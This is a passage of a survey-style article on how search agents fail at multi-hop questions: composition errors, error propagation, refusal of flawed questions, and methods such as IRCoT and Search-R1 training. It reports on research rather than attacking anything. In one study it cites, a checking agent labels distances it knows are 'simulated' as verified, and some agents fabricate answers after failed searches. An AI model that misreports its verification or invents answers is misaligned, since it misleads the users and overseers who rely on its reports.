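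The effect may matter less for models that reason before answering. In its thinking mode, Qwen3-8B did at least as well with all 18 documents as with only the two gold ones, but it produced about six times as much text as in its ordinary mode. Llama-3.1-8B, which has no thinking mode, fell from 40.5% with only the gold documents to an average of 23.3% with all 18. The study tested no models with more than 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in the strongest current agents, whose contexts are also far longer than 18 documents.

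### When step-by-step retrieval beats ideal evidence

Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, found that models sometimes score higher when they retrieve evidence in steps than when they are given all the gold evidence at once. Researchers often treat the score with gold evidence as the most that better searching could achieve. The study tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,186 chemistry questions with one to four hops. Each model answered under three conditions: closed-book, with all the gold paragraphs at once, and by retrieving passages in up to five steps, writing a partial answer after each step before choosing the next query.

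| Model | Closed-book | All gold paragraphs at once | Step-by-step retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 56.3% | 82.0% |
| Mistral Large | 32.3% | 72.6% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 71.7% | 80.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0% | 73.9% | 87.7% |
| Average of all 11 | 37.2% | 69.1% | 80.9% |

Every model performed better when it did its own retrieval. Astaraki and colleagues argue that working in stages helps a model handle a little evidence at a time and correct early mistakes.

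Part of the advantage may come from writing more. GPT-4o wrote an average of 10 tokens with the gold paragraphs, too few to work through the chain, and about 449 in the step-by-step condition. But this can't be the whole explanation, because models that reason before answering averaged at least 550 tokens with the gold paragraphs and still gained 9.7 points from retrieving. Those models did write several times more in the step-by-step condition, and the passages they retrieved may have contained useful details missing from the gold paragraphs. A cleaner comparison would give models the gold paragraphs one at a time and ask for the same partial answers.

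Step-by-step retrieval also introduced errors. Mistral Large answered 13.8% of the questions correctly only when it retrieved step by step, but it missed almost as many that it had answered correctly with the gold paragraphs, so the net gain was 2.7 points.

The study's analysis of failures suggests problems with both finding the evidence and combining it. On questions that a model couldn't answer closed-book, accuracy was 77.9% when the retrieved text included material on every hop and 49.2% when it missed at least one. Yet for 87.3% of the wrong answers, the retrieved text contained the correct answer. Astaraki and colleagues call these composition failures and treat combining the evidence as the bottleneck.

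The 87.3% figure overstates the share of errors that are composition failures, because a passage can mention the right compound without showing that it is the answer. In a stricter count, limited to runs that had retrieved something for every hop, composition failures still made up 58.6% of errors. This is a better estimate, though the check for each hop required only a mention of its main entity or relation.

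Some of the worst failures don't fit either category. In 11% to 24% of runs, depending on the model, the agent misread something early, settled on a chemically similar but wrong family of compounds, and kept searching competently for it. Accuracy was 37.1% in these runs and 89.5% in the others.

### Why the studies disagree

The four studies that let agents search define "having the evidence" differently. The last column gives the share of failures in which the model had the evidence by each study's definition.

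| Study | The model "has the evidence" if | Model that answers | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentHop* | It opened at least one section of every gold paper | The seven models in the tables above | 24% to 52% |
| *Demystifying Deep Search* | It found or could recall every fact, or found another sufficient route | GPT-5 | About 71% |
| Chen and colleagues | All the gold pages are among its ten passages | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 55% to 57% |
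| Astaraki and colleagues | The retrieved text contains the answer | 11 models of 2024 and 2025 | 87% |

The share of failures attributed to combining evidence is higher when the standard for having found it is looser. If a model gets credit for finding evidence because it can recall the facts only in isolation, or because the answer appears somewhere in the text, more of its failures will look like failures to combine.

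The tasks differ as well. AgentHop gives four answer options, so a model with the right papers only has to recognize the answer, but its tight budget makes those papers harder to find. WebDetective leaves the path out of the question, so even an agent that has opened every page it needs must work out which facts connect. A small reader such as the one in *DetouR* also fails at the last step much more often than a strong model would on any question.

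For sequential questions, the distinction between finding evidence and combining it is partly artificial, because each search depends on what the agent understood from the one before. The agent that looked for Joseph Hanks never retrieved the page on Thomas Lincoln, so this counts as a retrieval failure. But it already had a page that named Lincoln, and if it had read that page better, it would have had the right query. Recall and conversion, measured once at the end, can't distinguish this from a case where the agent wrote the right query and the search engine returned the wrong pages. To tell the two apart, evaluators would have to check at each hop whether the agent had already seen the name it needed to search for next.

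## What happens when a step goes wrong or a link does not exist?

In a sequential question, an early mistake can lead an agent to search for the wrong thing. Its later searches may all succeed, and it may finish with a real, well-sourced fact that doesn't answer the question. The same can happen when a question asks for a link that doesn't exist, such as a retired athlete's current team, and the agent substitutes something else.

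### A failed run, step by step

*HopRefusalBench*, which appeared in August 2026, gives an example. The question asks which team is the most valuable on the *Forbes* list among those in the same league as Bo Jackson's current team. Jackson retired from professional sports in the 1990s, so there is no such team. Kimi-K2.5 pointed this out when it had to answer from memory. With a search tool, the same model went wrong:

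1. The agent needs the bridge entity, which is the team Jackson plays for now.
2. It finds a true fact, that Jackson is an ambassador for the Chicago White Sox.
3. It treats this role as membership of the team, so the White Sox become the bridge entity.
4. The question now reduces to which team in the White Sox's league is worth the most.
5. After seven searches, the agent names that team as its answer.

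Only the third step is wrong. The other steps would be correct for an active White Sox player, and a reader who checked the final answer against *Forbes* would find no error.

Agents make the same kind of mistake on questions that do have answers. *PRO-Step* (Kim, Lee and Kim, 2026) describes an agent that needed facts about Vernon Sewell, mistook John Sewell for him, and gave a wrong answer at its second step. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), an agent had to identify a snooker match from the players' scoring breaks, the year the loser turned professional and the date of the referee's promotion, then add up the points. It settled on the 2021 UK Championship final, which doesn't fit, and kept to it until the end without resolving any of the three clues. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean search benchmark, calls this "candidate capture", meaning that the agent commits to a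 plausible candidate before checking all the earlier conditions.

In another case from Kim and colleagues, an agent searched for the television network NBC at an intermediate step when it needed CBS. It repeated the failed search four times and then made up an answer. This mistake should be easier to catch than the one about Bo Jackson, because an agent that finds nothing has a reason to doubt its query.

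A failed search often does little harm if a later one succeeds. Kim and colleagues looked at runs in which the first search missed the gold passage but a later one found it. On HotpotQA, Search-R1 reached 51.3% exact match in these runs, compared with 53.1% when its first search succeeded. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it scored higher in these runs (47.4% against 42.5%), but on single-hop PopQA it scored much lower (44.6% against 62.3%). The multi-hop comparison probably overstates how well the agent recovers, since a successful first search may have found only one of the passages needed to answer the question.

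A flawed step does not always lead to a wrong answer. In a sample of 1,500 multi-hop questions, a third of Search-R1's correct answers came from runs with at least one flawed step. A language model judged the steps, and its instructions also counted steps that added no information as flawed, so some of the flawed steps were unnecessary rather than wrong.

### Missing, extra and wrong hops

Yadav and colleagues sorted such flaws by comparing the number of hops a model made with the number the question required. Their 2025 study has seven categories:

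| Hops made | Category | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| As many as required | Fully correct | Made every required hop correctly |
| As many as required | Partially correct | Used a wrong document, entity or relation in at least one hop |
| Too few | Fully correct | Skipped a hop but made the others correctly |
| Too few | Partially correct | Skipped a hop and got another wrong |
| Too many | Trailing irrelevance | Finished the chain, then added irrelevant hops |
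| Too many | Early irrelevance | Made irrelevant hops before or between the required ones |
| Any number | Misinterpretation | Misunderstood the question from the start |

Yadav and colleagues had six models each answer 240 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They received the documents with each question, so the study covers errors in reading and reasoning but not in searching. Human annotators counted the hops in each response and assigned it a category. The researchers removed questions whose documents lacked the answer, which left 1,080 of the 1,440 responses.

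Extra hops were the most common error in all three datasets. Most models produced a fully correct chain about 80% of the time on 2WikiMultihopQA, while the larger models did so 45% to 65% of the time on MuSiQue. Fully correct chains were also less common when more hops were required. The smallest Llama model produced them 53% of the time at two hops, 16% at three and 9% at four. At four hops, 45% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses and 73% of the smallest Qwen model's had irrelevant hops before or between the required ones. All the four-hop percentages would fit a sample of just 11 questions. If so, each question accounts for about nine percentage points.

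The type of question could affect hop accuracy more than the number of documents does. The models made fully correct hops 94% to 100% of the time on bridge-comparison questions, which have four gold paragraphs, but only 50% to 68% of the time on ordinary comparisons, which have two. They often went wrong on ordinary comparisons because they kept exploring both options after they had enough to answer.

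Skipping a hop rarely led to a correct answer, and irrelevant hops did more harm early in the chain than after it. Annotators also flagged "overthinking", where a response included unnecessary details or checked the same fact more than twice. Overthinking rates ranged from 12% to 41% on HotpotQA and from 37% to 62% on MuSiQue. Yadav and colleagues call overthinking a systematic cause of wrong answers. However, the difficulty of a question may cause both the overthinking and the wrong answer.

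### Giving credit for steps

Most benchmarks give the same score to an agent that gets five of six steps right and one that fails at the first. *FinHopper* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit instead. Its 200 questions about stocks, funds and economic data have one to six hops, and each intermediate answer is an exact company, date, sector or event that the next step needs. For example, an agent might have to find which of four companies had the highest profit margin in a quarter before it can look up that company's sector.

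A response scores 1 if its final answer is correct. Otherwise, its score is

*S* = 0.5 × (recorded step answers that the response contains ÷ all recorded step answers)

A response that gets the final answer wrong but two of the four step answers right therefore scores 0.25. The table shows average scores for human experts and for three models from 2025 that reasoned before answering. All of them could use public search engines.

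| | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops | 6 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 50 | 50 | 39 | 21 | 19 | 21 |
| Human experts | 94.0% | 90.0% | 84.6% | 73.4% | 65.9% | 64.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.3% | 72.5% | 70.2% | 63.5% | 54.1% | 31.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.2% | 58.5% | 61.1% | 53.2% | 48.2% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.3% | 72.3% | 65.7% | 34.8% | 10.7% | 9.3% |

Wu and colleagues give 31.1% as the best model score at six hops, but Kimi K2 reached 38.0%. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the best of the three models at one hop and by far the worst at five and six. Its six-hop score was made up of 1.0 point for correct final answers and 8.3 points of partial credit. Since partial credit can't exceed 50 points, its responses contained about a sixth of the step answers, or about one per question. DeepSeek therefore seems to have gone wrong early in these questions, unless it found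 more of the step answers and left them out of its responses.

Because these scores include partial credit, they aren't success rates and can't be used to test the formula *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. They also don't show which step failed first. To find that out, Wu and colleagues read a fifth of the failed runs at each level and labeled the first major error in each. Bad planning accounted for 38%, misuse of tools for 31%, made-up facts that later steps relied on for 17%, and misreading a source for 14%. So in 69% of these runs, the first major error was in choosing what to look up or how to look it up.

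*SGR-Bench* (2026) also labels failed runs by their earliest cause, but only counts errors the agent never recovered from. It can therefore identify a different step than a rule that includes corrected errors. If an agent misreads a date, corrects it and later picks the wrong company, the misread date could be labeled the cause under the other rule, but *SGR-Bench* would label the choice of company.

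### How far an error travels

An error may enter a run long before it is visible in the output. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on questions that required web searches or calculation. For each run, they recorded where the first fatal error entered, how the agents reused it, and when the failure became visible.

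The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. Agents then reused the mistaken belief or plan a median of five times before the failure showed. Wang and colleagues call each reuse a "hop", which is different from a hop in a multi-hop question. Made-up facts surfaced after a median of 5 steps, compared with 8.5 for misread sources.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. The agents did not use that evidence in 60 of the 68. In 41 runs they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. In one of these, an agent that was supposed to check the others' work noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

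Noticing a problem didn't help much either. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem.

Claude, a language model, assigned all the labels behind these figures, and Wang and colleagues have not yet checked how often people would agree with them. The sample also contains only failures, so it leaves out any run in which an agent noticed contrary evidence, corrected itself and succeeded. The figure of 60 in 68 therefore doesn't measure how often agents ignore such evidence in general.

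Some of the wrong answers came from the software running the test, not from an agent. In 26 of 58 runs by one system, the model provider's content filter cut off the coordinating agent, and in 25 of these the software then issued the final answer itself. Wang and colleagues found this with a text search, so the finding doesn't depend on the labeling.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in teams of agents that were answering HotpotQA questions. They tested three Qwen models in six arrangements, such as debates and chains of command. When every agent received the error, average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points, presumably because the others still had the correct information. An agent working alone has no other agents to supply that information, so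 once it writes a wrong bridge entity into its context, every later step can draw on that error.

### Questions with a missing link

Some chains fail because the question asks for something that isn't there. MuSiQue's unanswerable copies test part of this problem by deleting a paragraph, but those questions still have answers elsewhere. The 889 questions in *HopRefusalBench* should have no answer in any source. They have three kinds of flaw:

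- **False premise** (486 questions): the question assumes something untrue, such as that Bo Jackson still plays.
- **Unknown answer** (317 questions): nobody knows the fact, such as who will host the Olympics in 2050.
- **Missing context** (86 questions): the question leaves out something necessary. One asks which criteria "we" had to meet to adopt the euro, without saying which country "we" are.

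The benchmark also controls where in the chain the flaw comes.

| Position of the flaw | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | 216 | Find Bo Jackson's current team, then the most valuable team in its league |
| Middle | 231 | Identify the competition that Eritrea first entered in Sydney, then its 2050 host, then the host's official language |
| Last | 442 | Identify the competition that Cuba first entered in 1900, then its 2050 host |

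Each multi-hop question was built from a flawed single-hop question in an older dataset by adding valid steps that follow links between Wikipedia articles. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then turned each chain into one question of two to five steps, counting the flawed one. In a manual check, 80 of 89 sampled questions met the main quality criteria.

Ten models answered every question twice, once from memory and once with a search tool. They were not told to watch for flawed questions. A refusal counted as correct only if it identified the actual flaw, for example by correcting a false premise or asking for the missing context. GLM-5.1, one of the ten models, also graded the responses and agreed with a human reviewer on 75 of 86 responses.

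| Model | Correct refusals from memory | Correct refusals with search | Answered anyway, with search | Ran out of searches | Correct refusals that search overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 41.4% | 42.9% | 50.6% | 4.6% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 32.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 6.5% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.6% | 26.8% | 46.7% | 23.3% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.5% | 25.2% | 72.7% | 0.1% | 36.4% |
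| Kimi-K2.6 | 36.8% | 24.0% | 39.9% | 33.9% | 46.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.5% | 18.7% | 39.4% | 40.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31.6% | 17.0% | 35.1% | 47.0% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.4% | 16.2% | 26.1% | 54.8% | 67.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 26.1% | 15.6% | 32.5% | 51.2% | 57.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.5% | 13.8% | 35.5% | 50.4% | 64.2% |

Even the best model refused for the right reason less than half the time. Search lowered this rate for all the other models, and reversed 20% to 67% of the refusals the models had got right from memory.

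With search, the models also correctly refused some questions that they had failed to refuse from memory. For GPT-5.4, the percentages correspond to about 92 correct refusals lost and 63 gained, a net loss of about 29 out of 889 questions. With only one run per question in each mode, some of these changes could be due to chance.

The models failed in two main ways. GPT-5.4 almost always gave an answer, while the GLM models and Qwen3.6-27B used up their eight searches on about half the questions and submitted nothing. A model can therefore have a low rate of wrong answers because it ran out of searches more often, rather than because it recognized more flaws.

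The main problem was that the models seldom refused. When they did, they gave the right reason 85% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. GLM-5.1 did so in 123 of its 125 refusals.

### Where the flaw comes, and what kind it is

All ten models refused correctly most often when the flaw was in the last step. Qwen3.5-397B correctly refused 55.4% of these questions, compared with 31.2% when the flaw was in the middle and 29.6% when it was at the start. GPT-5.4 refused 38.5% with the flaw at the end, 7.8% in the middle and 16.7% at the start. *HopRefusalBench* attributes this to the steps that follow an early flaw, which give the agent a plausible goal to work toward. For example, an agent asked for the official language of the 2050 Olympics host still has a language to search for after identifying the Olympics, while an agent asked only for the host has no later step to pursue.

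Chain length could explain part of the difference. A flaw in the middle needs a valid step on each side, so it shouldn't occur in two-step questions, which every model handled best. Comparing positions among three-step questions alone would separate the effect of position from that of length. The mix of flaws matters too, because false premises were the easiest to catch and make up only 41% of the questions with the flaw first, against 59% in the other two groups. Since that share is the same for flaws in the middle and at the end, it can't explain why those in the middle were harder to catch.

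With search, the models correctly refused between 17% and 59% of questions with a false premise, 11% to 27% of those with an unknown answer, and 1% to 12% of those with missing context. A source can directly contradict a false premise, but few pages state that a fact is unknown, and an agent that finds no answer may keep looking. When context is missing, search can make the problem harder to see by supplying a likely candidate for whatever the user left out.

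Agents sometimes went on to answer after finding a page that exposed the flaw. One question asks for the release date of the first number-one pop hit by the English scientist who wrote the *Principia Mathematica*. GPT-5.4's first search returned enough to identify Isaac Newton and see the mismatch. It went on to produce another 15,248 tokens, moved from Newton to the singer Olivia Newton-John, and gave the release date of "Magic", May 23, 1980. ("Magic" wasn't even Newton-John's first number one. "I Honestly Love You" topped the American chart in 1974.)

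When a retrieved document was the first thing to reveal the flaw, the agent kept searching and then answered anyway in 16% to 42% of runs. By the published counts, a document revealed the flaw first in at most about a third of any model's finished runs, and in only 14% of GPT-5.4's. In most runs, then, the agent would have had to recognize the problem without help from its sources.

### Limits of the test, and results with reasoning switched on

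*HopRefusalBench* used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. This seems to have had little effect, since Qwen3.5-397B scored 44.4% with a 2019 copy that matched the one the questions were based on. The limit of eight searches matters more, because agents that reached it got no final chance to answer or refuse, though many real systems would give them one. Among finished runs, GLM-5.1 refused correctly 28% of the time and GPT-5.4 25%, the reverse of their order across all runs. But the finished runs may be on easier questions.

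The main limitation is that the researchers switched off explicit reasoning in all ten models. Reasoning helps agents follow valid chains. In FinHopper, every model that Wu and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning scored higher overall with it. Its effect on refusals is less clear.

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more reasoning made OpenAI's o4-mini better at answering valid questions and worse at declining unanswerable ones. *DeclineCraft* (2026) compared 13 models with reasoning on and off. When they answered from memory, reasoning lowered the rate of correct abstention by an average of 14 points. When they received retrieved passages once before answering, reasoning raised the rate by an average of 11.6 points for six Qwen3 models and lowered it by the same average amount for the other seven models.

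Part of the 14-point drop may reflect a change in how the models declined. Among 3,404 pairs of responses from memory, reasoning turned 372 abstentions into denials of the question's premise, and 51 denials into abstentions. A denial would count as correct on *HopRefusalBench* if the premise is false. Reasoning could therefore raise or lower scores on that benchmark, and the best way to find out would be to rerun the same questions with reasoning switched on.

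Whether an agent abstains may depend as much on its training as on its reasoning. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents a search tool that could report that it had no answer. One agent, Search-R1, abstained on at most 0.8% of the questions that the tool couldn't answer, even when the tool flagged every one correctly. Its training had rewarded only correct final answers, so abstaining earned no reward.

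### The cost of refusing too readily

An agent can also refuse reasonable questions. *HopRefusalBench* can't measure this error because it contains no answerable questions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable. An agent that refuses 80% of those and 10% of the others makes 40 correct refusals and 95 mistaken ones.

How cautious an agent should be depends on the harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer is worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −*c*, the agent should answer when its chance of being right, *p*, satisfies

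*p* − (1 − *p*)*c* > 0, or equivalently *p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good (*c* = 1), the agent should answer when it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm (*c* = 4), the agent needs to be more than 80% sure. A benchmark that counts only correct answers sets *c* to zero, which makes guessing the best policy however unsure the agent is.

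The same reasoning applies to whether an agent should search at all. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* found that search raised accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0% and lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones by 12.8%. If both figures are in percentage points and both kinds of error are equally bad, search does more good than harm unless more than about 65% of the questions are unanswerable. If wrongly answering an unanswerable question is four times as bad as missing an answerable one, the threshold falls to about 32%. For most users, the share of unanswerable questions is probably well below both thresholds.

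An agent can sometimes state an assumption and answer on that basis instead of refusing. In the question about adopting the euro, Qwen3.5-397B, working from memory, assumed that "we" meant the United Kingdom. It pointed out that the UK had never adopted the euro, then explained the criteria for joining. *HopRefusalBench* counts this as a failure because the model didn't ask which country the user meant. Many users would still find the reply helpful, because they can see the assumption and correct it. Similarly, if an agent had said it was treating Bo Jackson's ambassador role as his current team, the reader could at least have seen the mistake.

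## Do splitting the question, searching more or training on search help?

Many of the failures described so far begin when the agent skips a search it needed or searches with the wrong words. Researchers have tried letting the model search again after each reasoning step, allowing it more searches or more attempts, and training it on the search task. Each of these has raised scores on multi-hop questions in at least some tests. They help less when one search is enough, and extra searching can make a model worse at recognizing that a question has no answer.

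### Searching between reasoning steps

Self-ask finds a missing bridge entity by having the model write follow-up questions. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, used each sentence of the model's reasoning as the next query instead. Their method, IRCoT, works as follows:

1. Search with the original question and keep the top few paragraphs (between two and eight).
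2. Show the model the question, the paragraphs collected so far and its reasoning so far, and keep only the first new sentence it writes.
3. Search with that sentence and add the results to the collection, up to a total of 15 paragraphs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model writes "answer is:" or reaches eight steps.
5. Give the collected paragraphs to a separate prompt that answers the question from scratch.

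One of their example questions is which country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured in. The article on the ride names the maker, Mack Rides, but not the country. Once the model has written a sentence that names the maker, a search with that sentence can find the article on Mack Rides, a German company.

Trivedi and colleagues compared IRCoT with a single search on 500 questions from each of four datasets. Both methods could keep at most 15 paragraphs, so IRCoT couldn't do better just by collecting more text. The table shows IRCoT's gains with a version of GPT-3. Questions in the last dataset, IIRC, are about a passage whose missing details are in linked articles.

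| Dataset | Gain in share of gold paragraphs found | Gain in answer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 11.3 points | 7.1 points |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 22.6 points | 13.2 points |
| MuSiQue | 12.5 points | 7.1 points |
| IIRC | 21.2 points | None |

GPT-3 did about as well on IIRC without search as with it, so its training may already have covered many of the facts. On the other datasets, better retrieval produced better answers. A model with 3 billion parameters using IRCoT beat GPT-3 using a single search, though GPT-3 is 58 times larger.

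Later tests with small models showed less benefit. Kim and colleagues, who developed PRO-Step, ran IRCoT with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on five datasets and got an average exact match of 23.9%, against 23.8% for a single search. IRCoT gained 6.4 points on Bamboogle but lost 4.7 on single-hop PopQA. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that IRCoT with a model of the same size did clearly worse than a single search (23.9% against 30.4% over seven datasets). Both teams used a search method that compares meanings, while the 2022 experiments used keyword search, and a better first search leaves less for later searches to add.

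IRCoT supplies missing bridge entities, but a weak model can also write a sentence that names the wrong entity, and IRCoT would use that sentence as the next query without checking or correcting it.

### Longer runs

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* introduced OverSearchQA, a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The researchers raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search, peaked at around seven and then leveled off, while correct refusals kept declining.

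Averaged over nine models that could search up to ten times, *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* reports that search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered correct refusals from 54.7% to 47.7%. (The changes of 24.0% and 12.8% given earlier are these same changes in relative terms. In percentage points they are 13.3 and 7.0, which leaves the break-even shares of unanswerable questions about the same.)

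The study also measures cost per correct response:

cost per correct response = total of (*g* + 0.25*x* + 500*s*) ÷ number of correct responses

Here *g* is the number of tokens the model writes for a question, *x* the number it reads and *s* the number of searches. The weights roughly follow commercial prices, and a correct refusal counts as a correct response. Search doubled the average cost from 382 to 765. The extra correct responses cost roughly 7,500 each, though this figure would be far lower on a test with fewer unanswerable questions.

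Moving o4-mini from low to high reasoning effort nearly tripled its cost per correct response, from 517 to 1,492, without improving its overall accuracy, which went from 60.4% to 60.0%. Poor search results made models search more. Replacing Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages raised the cost 3.6-fold and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about one percentage point.

OverSearchQA mixes single-hop and multi-hop questions, so the peak at seven searches may not apply to long chains. Results are similar on MADQA, a benchmark of 2,250 questions that people wrote about a set of 800 PDF files (*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, 2026). About 17% of the questions are multi-hop, drawing on several pages or documents. One asks for Minnesota's total excess permit revenue from 2014 to 2019, which requires one report that covers the years to 2018 and another for 2019.

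Gemini 3 Pro and a group of people both reached 82.2% accuracy with the same keyword search tool. After one query, people answered about 50% of the questions correctly, while Gemini answered about 12% and needed around nine steps to catch up. Caution may partly explain this gap, since an agent that finds the right page at once and then checks another still counts as unfinished after one step. People scored 99.4% when they were given the right pages, so almost all their earlier errors came from searching.

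The gain from repeated searching depended on which single-retrieval system it replaced. GPT-5 scored 49.6% with OpenAI's built-in file search, which retrieves once, and 77.7% as an agent that could search repeatedly. On questions that span several documents, its score rose from 25% to 74%. Gemini 3 Pro gained only 3.6 points over Google's file search, and file search scored slightly higher than the agent on both kinds of multi-hop question, though the differences are small enough to be chance. Neither comparison isolates the effect of repeated searching, because the search tool changed as well.

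In the most expensive approach in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote programs that worked through the whole collection and called further copies of the model. This approach scored 70.5% on the 500 test questions, while the same model with keyword search scored 80.6%. It processed more than 270 million tokens and cost $850, or $1.70 per question.

### Parallel attempts and summaries

Running several attempts at once helps if they fail on different questions and there is some way to pick the right answer. Suppose an agent is right 60% of the time. If it has a 60% chance of getting each question right, taking the majority answer from five independent attempts raises accuracy to at least 68%. If it always gets the same 60% of questions right, five attempts are no better than one.

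Different searchers can complement one another more than repeated runs of one model do. On MADQA, people solved 54 questions that Gemini missed, and Gemini solved 53 that people missed. Always picking the right answer when only one of them had it would give about 93% accuracy, compared with 82% for either one. Pairs of models with similar accuracy agreed with each other more often than Gemini agreed with people, so combining models would probably help less.

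Even many attempts can't supply something that none of them finds, as with Kimi K2's 128 attempts at each WideSearch table.

Summarizing the context addresses a different failure. On WebDetective, GPT-5 sometimes had every fact it needed but succeeded only after the researchers removed the rest of its search history. A summary could also drop irrelevant pages, but the agent has to decide what to keep before it knows which details matter. In the Amherst chain, a summary written after the first search might record that the town had a church but leave out the word "Wesleyan", which the agent needs for its next query.

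### Training with a search engine

Unlike instructions and search limits, reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model attempts many questions, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. In Search-R1, the model can search repeatedly, up to a set limit. The reward is 1 if its final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't.

The attempt also contains text from the search engine. Jin and colleagues left this text out of the adjustment, so that training affected only the model's own reasoning and queries. When they included this text, average exact match dropped from 43.1% to 34.3%.

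They trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. The table compares the trained 7-billion-parameter model with an untrained one that searched once.

| Dataset | Type | Single search | Search-R1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Single-hop | 34.9% | 48.0% | 13.1 points |
| TriviaQA | Single-hop | 58.5% | 63.8% | 5.3 points |
| PopQA | Single-hop | 39.2% | 45.7% | 6.5 points |
| HotpotQA | Multi-hop | 29.9% | 43.3% | 13.4 points |
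| 2WikiMultihopQA | Multi-hop | 23.5% | 38.2% | 14.7 points |
| MuSiQue | Multi-hop | 5.8% | 19.6% | 13.8 points |
| Bamboogle | Multi-hop | 20.8% | 43.2% | 22.4 points |

The average gain was about 16 points on the multi-hop sets and 8 on the single-hop ones. The model also searched more often as training went on, which fits the idea that it had learned to follow chains.

But some of the gain probably doesn't come from searching. Jin and colleagues also trained a model with no search engine, and it averaged 27.6%, against 10.6% for an untrained model that wrote out its reasoning. Training on exact match teaches a model to give short answers in the expected form, which raises its score even if the content of its answers is no more accurate. A fairer control would be a single-search model trained with the same reward.

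The reward is also the same for a lucky guess as for a correct answer reached through sound reasoning, and an agent that goes wrong only at the last step gets nothing. Kim and colleagues tried to fix this in PRO-Step by judging each step separately. A large model labeled the steps in 31,728 runs as sound or flawed, and a smaller model learned to imitate its judgments. The smaller model then helped choose between alternative next steps, and the agent learned to prefer the better one.

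PRO-Step averaged 34.5% exact match over five datasets, against 32.0% for Search-R1. Its largest lead was on 2WikiMultihopQA (44.1% against 34.9%), but its training data included 1,000 questions from that dataset, while Search-R1's included none. Removing only the step judge lowered PRO-Step's average to 32.7%, which suggests that judging individual steps added about two points.

### DR Tulu 2 and simulated search

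Training on the live web is slow and expensive because a single attempt can involve hundreds of searches. *DR Tulu*, from 2025, trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with web search tools, first on example runs and then by reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released a 4-billion-parameter successor on December 1, 2026. Ai2 trained it entirely in simulated search environments, according to *Introducing DR Tulu 2*.

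"Simulated" here means that the agent searches a stored collection of real pages. Chen, Faria and colleagues, in *DR Tulu 2*, start with a set of documents and as few as 100 seeds, such as the names of companies. An existing agent explores the documents from each seed, then writes a question and a way to check the answer. The software predicts what a trainee might search for, fetches matching pages from the web once and adds them to the collection. (ZeroSearch, which *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) mentions, goes further and replaces the search engine with a language model.)

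The researchers then tested the agents on the live web:

| Training | Accuracy on the live web | Search fees during training | Waiting time for searches, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | None | None |
| Live web | 35.4% | $4,548 | 186 seconds |
| Stored collection | 38.2% | $17.52 | 0.8 seconds |

Training on stored pages therefore worked at least as well as training on the live web, at a small fraction of the cost. The final model averaged 49.3% across ten benchmarks, compared with 39.6% for the best earlier open agent built for this kind of research. But it scored only 44.6% on BrowseComp, where the leading models of September 2026 scored around 90%.

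These benchmarks don't separate questions by number of hops, so their averages can't show whether training helped more on questions with many hops. Training may have taught the agent to keep searching when a query fails. An agent trained with a weaker search tool searched more persistently, and then did better on the live web, than one trained with a stronger tool. If the first query often fails during training, giving up early rarely earns a reward. Persistence should help with hard questions but could waste searches on easy or unanswerable ones.

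### Sending each question down the right route

An agent that recognized single-hop questions could answer them with little computation and use more on the rest. In *Adaptive-RAG*, Jeong, Baek and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier to decide whether a question should be answered from memory, with one search, or with repeated searches using IRCoT.

To label the training questions, they ran all three routes and recorded the simplest one that gave the right answer. If all three failed, they chose a single search for questions from single-hop datasets and repeated searches for the others. The labels therefore depend on which model is used as well as on the number of hops. For example, a two-hop question that the model can answer from memory is assigned to the first route.

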